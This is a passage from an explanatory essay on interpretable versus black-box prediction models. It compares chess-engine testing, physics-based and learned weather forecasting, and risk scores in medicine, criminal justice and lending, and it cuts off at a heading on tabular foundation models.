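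The deletion would almost certainly have failed the simplification test, because it weakened the engine by 3.7 to 4.6 normalized points, well above the 1.75-point loss that the test is designed to exclude. The maintainers judged that removing the code was worth the loss, so even this project sometimes sets aside its statistical rule.

### Why chess is easy to judge

The rules of chess determine who won, so nobody has to trust a panel of judges or an automatic score like BLEU. A computer can also play a game in under a minute and repeat it thousands of times, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Cox's worry about prediction under new conditions hardly applies, because the rules stay the same.

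Even so, the developers have to design their tests carefully. Top engines draw almost every game from a balanced opening, so Fishtest uses openings that favour one side. An engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 clearly outperforms its opponent but leads by only about 60 Elo points. Ratings also depend on the opponents and the time allowed, which matters when researchers use Elo to rank other kinds of models, such as those that predict from tables of data.

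On a programmers' forum, amchess and syzygy (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, argued about the deletion of the old evaluation formula. The user amchess valued the formula as a teaching tool because players could compare its evaluations with the network's and look for patterns in the differences. He said he knew grandmasters who found this useful. He also wanted to switch off individual terms to imitate weaker players. syzygy replied that the formula was a lot of code to maintain and that the decision belonged to the maintainers. Fishtest could measure any loss of playing strength from the deletion, but not the loss to players who used the formula to learn.

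## Weather forecasting: physical equations against models learned from past weather

Weather forecasters, like chess programmers, soon find out whether their models were right. But the rules of chess are fixed, while the weather regularly breaks local records for heat, cold and wind, so Cox's worry about prediction under new conditions applies here. The outcome also differs from that in chess. Learned models now beat physical ones on most standard measures, yet ECMWF (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts), the US weather service and the UK Met Office have all kept their physical models.

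### How a physical forecast works

A physical forecast applies stated equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. The leading example is ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS, which works in three steps:

1. The computer combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short-range forecast. The result, known as the analysis, is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.
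2. It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and gives each cell a temperature, a wind, a humidity and so on.
3. It uses the equations to calculate how each value will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast.

One term in the equations describes how wind carries warm or cold air. Suppose a cell 9 km wide is at 20°C, and a wind of 10 metres per second blows in from a neighbouring cell at 17°C. In five minutes the air moves 3 km, a third of the cell's width, so the new temperature is roughly 20 − ⅓ × (20 − 17) = 19°C. Real models use more elaborate arithmetic and add terms for sunlight, evaporation and many other processes.

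Some processes are too small for the grid. The rising air in a thundercloud may be only a kilometre or two across, so modellers estimate the combined effect of such clouds from the average conditions in each cell. These approximations, called parametrisations, are a common source of error. ECMWF revised its parametrisation for thunderstorms in May 2026, partly because the model too often left heavy rain in one place when it should have moved inland from the sea (ECMWF, 2026).

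The IFS is white-box in the sense that specialists can read its equations and every intermediate number it calculates stands for something physical. But nobody can follow a whole run, because a single moment of global weather can take more than 235 million numbers to describe, even on a grid coarser than the one ECMWF uses. Readable equations also don't guarantee a quick diagnosis. The IFS underestimated a heatwave in France on 30 April 2025, and Lang and Magnusson reported in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that ECMWF was still investigating why.

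Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 forecasts in this ensemble, called members, predict a storm, the forecast probability of a storm is 30%.

### How a model learns from past weather

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that Google DeepMind trained to forecast the weather without physical equations. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Google DeepMind adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the mean squared error between its predictions and the weather of 1979 to 2017, first on single steps and later on sequences of up to 12 steps, or three days.

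Training a model on squared error pushes its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes, which can understate extremes. Suppose a storm has an even chance of dropping 20 mm of rain on a town or missing it. A forecast of 20 mm has a squared error of 0 or 400, averaging 200, while a forecast of 10 mm always has a squared error of 100. Training therefore favours 10 mm, even though that amount will not fall in either case. Forecasts from such models look blurred, especially several days ahead.

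GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids this by producing many forecasts. For each step, it starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, as *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains. Different noise leads to a different forecast, so repeated runs form an ensemble.

ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has two versions. AIFS Single, like GraphCast, makes one forecast and was trained to minimize squared error. AIFS ENS uses random noise inside the network to make an ensemble of 51 forecasts, called members. Its developers trained it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the members and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower scores are better. In the storm example,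 an ensemble gets a better score by including both possibilities. A large ensemble split evenly between 0 and 20 mm scores 10 − 5 = 5 whichever occurs, while one in which every member predicts 10 mm scores 10.

All these models depend on physical modelling for their training data. Observations of past weather have gaps, so ECMWF combined them with a version of the IFS to reconstruct the global weather of past decades. The result, ERA5, is the main training data for nearly all learned global models. Stockfish's first networks similarly learned from scores from engine searches.

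Most learned models also start each forecast from the IFS analysis. An experimental ECMWF model avoids both forms of dependence by learning from observations alone. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that now runs in real time.

### Scorecards, WeatherBench and the main results

Forecasters summarise a comparison of two models in a scorecard, a grid of coloured squares. Each square stands for one variable, such as temperature, at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The colour shows which model had the smaller error and by how much. Lam and colleagues' scorecard had 1,380 squares, covering 69 combinations of variable and height at 20 lead times.

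WeatherBench is a public benchmark that provides forecasts from different models, and data for checking them, on common grids, so outsiders can repeat a comparison without running the models. Most scorecards use root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, for single forecasts and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for ensembles.

The table's GraphCast results come from Lam and colleagues, its GenCast results from Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (*GenCast*, 2023), and its AIFS ENS results from Lang and Magnusson. The last two rows come from Clare, Hahner and colleagues (*Implementation of AIFS v2*) and Snell (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). HRES was ECMWF's most detailed single physical forecast.

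| Learned model | Physical rival | Lead time | Result for the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | HRES | up to 10 days | better on 90.3% of 1,380 targets |
| GenCast | IFS ensemble | up to 15 days | better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets |
| AIFS ENS | IFS ensemble | medium range | up to 25% better, but worse on wind near the ground |
| AIFS Single v2 | IFS | medium range | about 10% lower errors in wave height |
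| AIFS-SUBS (experimental) | IFS long-range ensemble | 2 to 6 weeks | equal skill |

Counting squares on the scorecard gives temperature in the stratosphere the same weight as temperature near the ground. This lowered GraphCast's score, because it did worst high up. With the highest level excluded, GraphCast was significantly better than HRES on 96.9% of targets. The scorecard also left out rain, because ERA5's rain data have known biases. On the main measure of large-scale pressure patterns, GraphCast's error was about 7% to 14% lower than HRES's.

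Blurring a forecast can lower its squared error, so Lam and colleagues also blurred each model's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its errors. GraphCast still did better on 88% of targets, so blurring explains little of its lead. DeepMind was judging its own models, but ECMWF, which had spent decades developing the physical model they outperformed, later got similar results with AIFS.

The learned models also need much less computing to run. HRES took about an hour on a supercomputer to produce a ten-day forecast, while GraphCast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. GenCast produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. TechSpot reports that the US weather service's learned model uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical counterpart. These figures exclude training, which took four weeks on 32 chips for GraphCast. HRES also used a grid with cells two and a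 half times narrower, so the comparison with it is uneven.

### Record-breaking weather

Good average scores may not show how well a model forecasts record heat, which is rare but can kill many people. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, these records were broken 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for thousands of heat records because it covers many cells.

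Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and a Chinese model, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than every learned model at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by wider margins, as if the most extreme weather in their training data loosely capped their predictions. The results for 2018 were similar.

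A test that looks only at days when records fell can reward a bad forecaster, because someone who predicted record heat every day would do very well on it. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both models had predicted a record, and used measures that count false alarms. HRES still did better. Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly (*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

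In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the study had compared two different kinds of forecast. The learned models it tested had been trained to minimize squared error, so they predicted an average of the possible outcomes, like the 10 mm in the storm example. HRES predicted one possible outcome, which can be as extreme as the real weather. Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged this difference but expected learned ensembles to have similar difficulty predicting record-breaking weather, because they learn from the same data.

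Wessel and colleagues tested that expectation on temperatures over land in 2022, at lead times of 12 to 120 hours. They compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (a newer Google model). They also included a statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble, because most agencies adjust a model's raw output before issuing a final forecast. They judged predictions of whether a record would be broken by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not).

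| Ensemble | CRPS, reduction from raw IFS at 72 hours | Brier score for heat records, reduction at 72 hours | Heat records above every member, 12 to 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction is itself a white-box model. For each place and lead time, it adjusts the ensemble's average with a straight line and a seasonal curve, and its spread with another line. These adjustments use six coefficients, which Wessel and colleagues fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction closed more than half the gap between the physical forecast and WeatherNext 2 on both scores. However, the corrected forecast predicted about 40% more records than occurred.

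The choice of reference data also affects the result. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the raw IFS had better Brier scores for records than both learned models at 72 hours, but not at 84 hours. They then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, a more independent reference. Against the stations, WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen reduced it by 7% and 16%.

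The station results are good evidence that the best learned ensembles predicted record heat better than the physical ensemble in 2022. They weaken the claim that learned models cannot go beyond their training data, but they cover only one variable in one year. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold, wind, rain or tropical cyclones. In a May 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues cited studies in which learned models predicted the paths of cyclones better than physical models did, but their intensity worse. Lang and Magnusson describe an Alpine storm in April 2025 that brought up to 446 mm of rain in a day. Both of ECMWF's ensembles underestimated the heaviest rain, but AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably in part because its grid is coarser.

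### What the agencies run in late 2026

In 2023, ECMWF began running learned models from technology companies experimentally alongside the IFS. It then tested its own model for some months with its member states and other users. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS Single became operational on 25 February 2025, meaning that ECMWF supports it around the clock. AIFS ENS followed on 1 July.

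ECMWF upgraded the IFS and AIFS together on 12 May 2026, after giving users several months of test data. It dropped HRES as a separate product because HRES duplicated one run of the physical ensemble, but the IFS continues.

While preparing for that upgrade, ECMWF ran a two-month test in which it started several learned models from the new IFS analysis (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). The new analysis had improved the IFS's own forecasts, but it made those of GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS worse. Developers had trained all three further on older analyses, and the models were sensitive to the change. According to Clare and colleagues, AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%.

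ECMWF fixed most of this by training AIFS further on data from the new version. It stopped running GraphCast, Aurora and two other outside models, partly because of the test and partly because newer models had overtaken them.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three forecasting systems, AIGFS, AIGEFS and the hybrid HGEFS, in December 2025. NOAA made AIGFS by further training a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 learned forecasts. It needs 9% of the computing power of the physical ensemble, and early tests suggested that its forecasts stay useful 18 to 24 hours longer, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

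The third system combines the learned ensemble with the physical one, for a total of 62 members. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that this hybrid consistently did better than either ensemble alone in NOAA's initial tests. The physical forecasts therefore still added useful information. NOAA is also building new physical models. CIRES's *NOAA weather forecasting hits key milestone with Rapid Refresh Forecast System debut* (2026) describes one, launched in November 2026, that makes detailed hourly forecasts for North America and replaces several older regional systems.

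The Met Office has been slower to adopt learned models. Its operational model is physical, and it is developing a learned one, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. According to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, FastNet's RMSE is now comparable to the physical model's, but the public release is still experimental.

### How much readability mattered

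ECMWF put AIFS ENS into operation because of its test results, although nobody can say what each of its 229 million parameters does. In its spring 2026 newsletter, ECMWF (2026) made a reliability argument for keeping physical models, writing that it aims to combine them with learned models, not replace them, and to keep its forecasts robust. Retiring the IFS would also be difficult in practice, because every AIFS forecast starts from the IFS analysis.

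The Met Office comes closest to defending interpretability for its own sake. AI Magazine (2026), reporting the views of the Met Office's AI chief, describes physical models as an "interpretable framework" that helps forecasters understand why the atmosphere behaves as it does, and calls this insight essential for trust. But FastNet has only recently matched the physical model's RMSE, so the Met Office has probably lost little accuracy so far by preferring an interpretable model.

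Agencies have put more work into making learned forecasts physically consistent. The first version of AIFS ENS predicted traces of rain in deserts where none fell. ECMWF reduced the problem in the second version by building in limits, such as a rule that rainfall cannot be negative. These limits make the model's behaviour more transparent, but not its internal workings.

A model's physical faults may not show up in its scorecard. The first version of AIFS Single misrepresented the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Clare and colleagues report that the second version represents it correctly, but that this and other gains in realism did not directly improve the model's scores. Meteorologists could see the fault because they knew from physics what the winds should look like.

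## Risk scores in medicine, courts and lending

Hospitals, courts and lenders use predictions to make decisions about individuals, who may want to know the reasons. Most of their data are tabular, arranged in rows and named columns such as a patient's age and blood pressure. White-box models have their strongest record on tabular data, although the best-known comparisons are less clear-cut than people who cite them often suggest.

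### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another the network led by about 0.02.

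The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the network on patients, because a separate program that learned readable rules had produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the treatment there saved many of them. But a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that lowered it.

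The team assumed the network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received extra care. The team chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care, so a model scored better if it gave them a low risk. Cox had warned that held-back data from old conditions cannot test predictions about new ones, and using this model would have changed the conditions.

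In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They fitted an additive model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data and people can look at. The model has 46 terms for single variables and 10 for pairs of variables. Its age curve rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. If we ignore the pair terms, that difference of about 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Microsoft later released a version of the method called the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

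| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single variables only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a black-box combination of many small models) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison does not include the neural network from the 1990s, but that model reportedly beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would give it a score of roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model. A later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes the two as equally accurate. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so differences of 0.01 may be due to chance, but there is no sign that readability reduced accuracy.

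The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Doctors can delete or redraw the curve for any of these conditions. But they have to know enough medicine to recognise the error, and they could miss a mistake that looks plausible.

### CORELS and COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their COMPAS scores, and argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) used these records to test whether a short list of rules could match COMPAS.

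Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

They set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the predictions. There are far too many lists to try them all, but CORELS can rule out most early. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35, and the first four rules of another list already misclassify 34% of all the people. However that list continues, its total cannot fall below 0.34 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.36, so CORELS discards every list that starts with those four rules. When the search ends, the remaining list is provably the best one for the training data, given the conditions that CORELS could choose from.

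Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times on 6,907 records, holding back a different tenth of them each time. Seven runs produced nearly the same rule list that Rudin prints, but their second rule covers ages 21 and 22 instead of 21 to 23. Their list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

The other three runs added a rule that predicts arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore depends on which records the researchers held back.

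On average, the lists' predictions were correct for about 66.5% of the people held back for testing, and COMPAS's for about 66.0%. The difference, about 35 people, is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the result is a tie. Random forests did no better on the same data.

### Disputes over the comparison

ProPublica's data contain an error that makes both models look more useful than they are. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 people who were screened with COMPAS less than two years before ProPublica stopped collecting data. ProPublica had kept them because they reoffended, but had dropped people screened in the same period who did not. This raised the two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

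Without those 998 people, COMPAS is right 65.8% of the time, but predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 63.8% of the time. Angelino and colleagues used the uncorrected file, so their comparison does not show how well CORELS would do on the corrected one.

The comparison was also uneven. CORELS learned from Broward County's own records and optimized directly for accuracy. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated 5 or more as a prediction of arrest, which discards some of the information in the score. On the other hand, COMPAS draws on a survey of more than 130 questions, while the CORELS lists use only age, sex and criminal record.

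COMPAS may itself be a simple model. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), described it as logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. If so, the comparison was between two simple models, one of them secret. It is good evidence against buying a secret score but weak evidence about complex models, for which the tie with random forests is more relevant.

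The secrecy of COMPAS also caused problems. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which the risk score changes with age in a straight line. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that the Florida scores did not fit a straight line. ProPublica had assumed that they did when it concluded that COMPAS depends on race, so that conclusion may be wrong. Northpointe replied that the equation was only an informal description.

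A long survey also creates more chances for error. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that if people enter 1% of more than 130 answers wrongly, most surveys will contain a mistake. However, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written about a different study, objects that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker say the violence score uses no more than 26 items. At the same 1% error rate, that lowers the chance of a relevant mistake from about 75% to 23%. Officials have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors.

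Like COMPAS, CORELS wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones, the disparity ProPublica had criticised, although its rules do not mention race. The rules suggest why, since they depend on age and past offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and have longer records. Rudin, Wang and Coker do not recommend using the list, but they value that people can read and criticise it. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) criticise the routine use of such records as a benchmark for ignoring the complexities of criminal justice.

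Courts and parole boards have readable alternatives. According to *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2020), some US states use transparent arithmetic scores to set the terms of parole and probation, while others buy commercial tools such as COMPAS.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public contest. It supplied data on about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes and asked entrants to predict who would fall seriously behind on repayments. According to Rudin, the instructions were to build a black box and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model that people could read in full.

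Slides from one of Rudin's talks give an accuracy of 73.8% for her team's model, about 73% for the best black box and 71.8% for the entry that won first prize. The first-prize entry, from IBM Research, was a short set of readable rules, so only the 73% figure is for a black box. Rudin's team received a separate award, the FICO Recognition Prize.

These figures make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but they do not show that the readable model was better, because they come from a contestant and a lead of 0.8 percentage points is only about 80 applicants in 10,000. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes another small additive model for the contest data, which a computer found in 3.15 seconds. Rudin writes that the organisers had not expected a readable model to do so well, although Hoadley had reported in 2001 that an additive scorecard at the same company slightly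 outperformed a neural network.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Additive models also make it easier for lenders to obey the law. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, people whom a lender refuses are entitled to the specific main reasons. The official commentary on the rules adds that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. For scoring systems, one method it accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. With made-up numbers:

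| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Late payments | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The lender would tell this applicant that they were using too much of their available credit and had applied for credit too often.

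This works because each factor has its own points. Suppose a black box rejects applicants only if they use most of their credit and have recently opened an account. Changing either fact would reverse the decision, so there is no single correct way to divide responsibility for it between them. When a model contains thousands of such combinations, two explanation methods may produce different reasons for the same rejection. US law does not ban black boxes, but a lender that uses one must be able to defend the reasons it gives.

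The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that computers make without human involvement. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether explanations under the regulation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice gave a partial answer in February 2025, in a case about a customer whom a phone company refused after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A lender with a readable model therefore still has to explain it in plain language.

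US lenders still relied heavily on FICO scores in 2025 and 2026. FICO publishes the main factors in its standard score and their rough importance (payment history counts for about 35%), but it keeps the formula secret. Some online lenders, such as Upstart, use machine-learning models with far more variables. Lenders rarely publish their models, so it is hard to say how many of these models are interpretable.

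### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin's general argument concerns decisions that can seriously harm people. She finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods on well-prepared data with meaningful columns. Readability can improve accuracy, because it helps people notice faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

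She then argues that post-hoc explanations do not solve the problem. If an explanation agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when. Black boxes are also hard to combine with outside knowledge. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to adjust for it without knowing how much weight the score gives to anything else. Finally, a company can profit from a secret model while other people suffer from its mistakes. Rudin would therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a black box.

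Rudin concedes that explanation methods can find some faults. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular kind of machine, and she thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

Most of her objections to black boxes apply even when the black boxes are more accurate. In that case, people have to weigh those objections against the harm from a readable model's worse predictions, so it matters a great deal how often accurate readable models exist.

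### Why many good models may include a simple one

Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect conflicts with Breiman's claim that accuracy generally requires complexity, because a large set of almost equally good models is likely to include simple ones.

In a toy example, each model is a single number, and a model is simple if it has one decimal place. Every number is then within 0.05 of a simple one, so any interval of width 0.1 contains a simple model. If all the models from 0.32 to 0.58 predict almost equally well, two separate intervals of that width fit in the range, and it contains at least two simple models, here 0.4 and 0.5. If only the models from 0.43 to 0.46 predict well, the range is too narrow to guarantee a simple model, and in this case it contains none.

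*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* generalises this. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. Each ball of radius δ in the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as non-overlapping balls that fit inside it. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that such models exist, but only under stated assumptions.

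Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. If chance strongly influences who is arrested again, no model can predict rearrest well, and many will do about equally badly. Measuring a Rashomon set directly is difficult, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large. This is the case for both the COMPAS and FICO data.

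The argument fails if simple models cannot come close to complex ones. They plausibly can when the inputs are age and prior offences, but no short rule about individual pixels will approximate a neural network that recognises birds. The argument is also weaker where there is little noise, because small flaws in a model then reduce its accuracy and fewer models are nearly as good as the best. This may partly explain why Stockfish's handwritten formula fell about 90 Elo points behind a network.

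Even where the argument holds, a model can be mathematically simple, like a lower-degree polynomial, and still be hard for people to read. Finding a readable model may also take a lot of computing or expert effort.

A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for courts, because models that are equally accurate overall can give different predictions for the same person, as the CORELS lists did for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. If a court used the list with the less favourable prediction, he could read it, but he would not learn from it why the court had chosen it over an equally accurate list with a better prediction for him.

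### Mirai and AsymMirai

Medical images are a harder test for Rudin's position. Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from mammograms. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett et al., 2024) describes a simpler version that Rudin and her colleagues built.

Researchers first gave Mirai mammograms in which they had replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention. This showed that Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts.

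AsymMirai uses only those differences:

1. The first part of Mirai's network converts each of the four standard images into numbers that describe the tissue at each location.
2. AsymMirai compares these numbers at matching locations in the left and right breasts.
3. It finds the area with the greatest difference in each of the two standard views and averages the two differences to produce a risk score.

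AsymMirai is only partly a white-box model. A radiologist can see which area produced its score, but not what the numbers for that area mean, because they come from an opaque network.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai, AUC | Mirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues call this similar performance, but Mirai's lead was statistically significant for every period, and they do not report a non-inferiority margin. For comparison, *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a study of other patients in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard clinical risk model, had 0.61. Simplifying Mirai thus lost almost as much accuracy as Mirai had gained over the clinical model. This result is strong evidence of a trade-off, especially as it comes from Rudin's own group.

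AsymMirai also only partly explains Mirai. The correlation between their scores is about 0.7, so one accounts for roughly half the variation in the other. Both models are less accurate for African American women than for white women, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to Mirai's training data, which included few African American patients.

Seeing the location behind a risk score helps radiologists spot some errors. AsymMirai gave a 73-year-old woman a high score, but the highlighted area showed that poor positioning of the breast had probably caused the score. Mirai also ranked her risk above that of 84% of patients, but gave no indication of why.

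AsymMirai's three-year AUC was much higher, at 0.92, among women for whom it highlighted nearly the same area in successive mammograms. But this group had only 183 women, and the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off for "nearly the same" after seeing the results, so the finding needs testing on new patients.

### What hospitals use

Doctors have used readable point scores for decades. US pneumonia guidelines recommend one from 1997, the Pneumonia Severity Index, which researchers derived from the same 14,199 patients that Caruana and colleagues later studied.

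Algorithms now produce some of these scores, such as 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients. It gives one or two points for each of six signs, most of them patterns in a recording of brain activity. A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a score of 3 means 50%. According to Rudin's slides for a talk against using explained black boxes, two US hospital systems had adopted it by about 2021, which cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6% and let them monitor 2.82 times as many patients. These are the developers' own figures, and the slides do not show how much of the improvement came from readability.

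Hospitals can also buy opaque models. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised Clairity Breast, a deep-learning model that, like Mirai, predicts five-year breast cancer risk from mammograms. US regulators evidently do not require that doctors be able to follow such a model's computation.

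## Prediction from tables: what large benchmarks show in 2025 and 2026

Most of the comparisons in medicine, courts and lending used a single dataset, and the people who ran them often had a stake in the result. In June 2025, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provided a broader test by ranking prediction methods on 51 tables of real data. The ranking includes both the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the readable model that grew out of the pneumonia research, and tabular foundation models, a new kind of black-box model.

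### Fitting and reading an EBM

A computer builds an EBM's curves for columns and pairs of columns in small steps:

1. It divides each column into bins, such as ages 70 to 74, and starts with every curve flat at zero.
2. It takes one column, say age, and compares the current predictions with the truth in each bin. If the model gives people over 70 a 6% risk and 15% of them have had a heart attack, the computer raises the age curve there slightly, by much less than the full correction.
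3. It does the same for the next column and cycles through all of them, often thousands of times. Because each step is so small, columns with overlapping information end up sharing the effect, whichever comes first.
4. It then freezes these curves, looks for the pairs of columns that would most reduce the remaining errors, and fits a small grid of values for each pair.

To make a prediction, the model looks up one value per curve and adds them. With made-up values, an EBM might estimate the probability that a 72-year-old man has had a heart attack like this:

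| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.2 |
| Age 72 | +0.9 |
| Male | +0.4 |
| Describes his health as "fair" | +0.5 |
| Former smoker | +0.1 |
| Age and sex together | −0.1 |
| Total | −1.4 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. The list is the whole computation, so it is a faithful explanation. A doctor who doubts the +0.5 can look at the full curve for general health. Real EBMs have longer lists, with one entry for each column and each chosen pair.

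### What a tabular foundation model does instead

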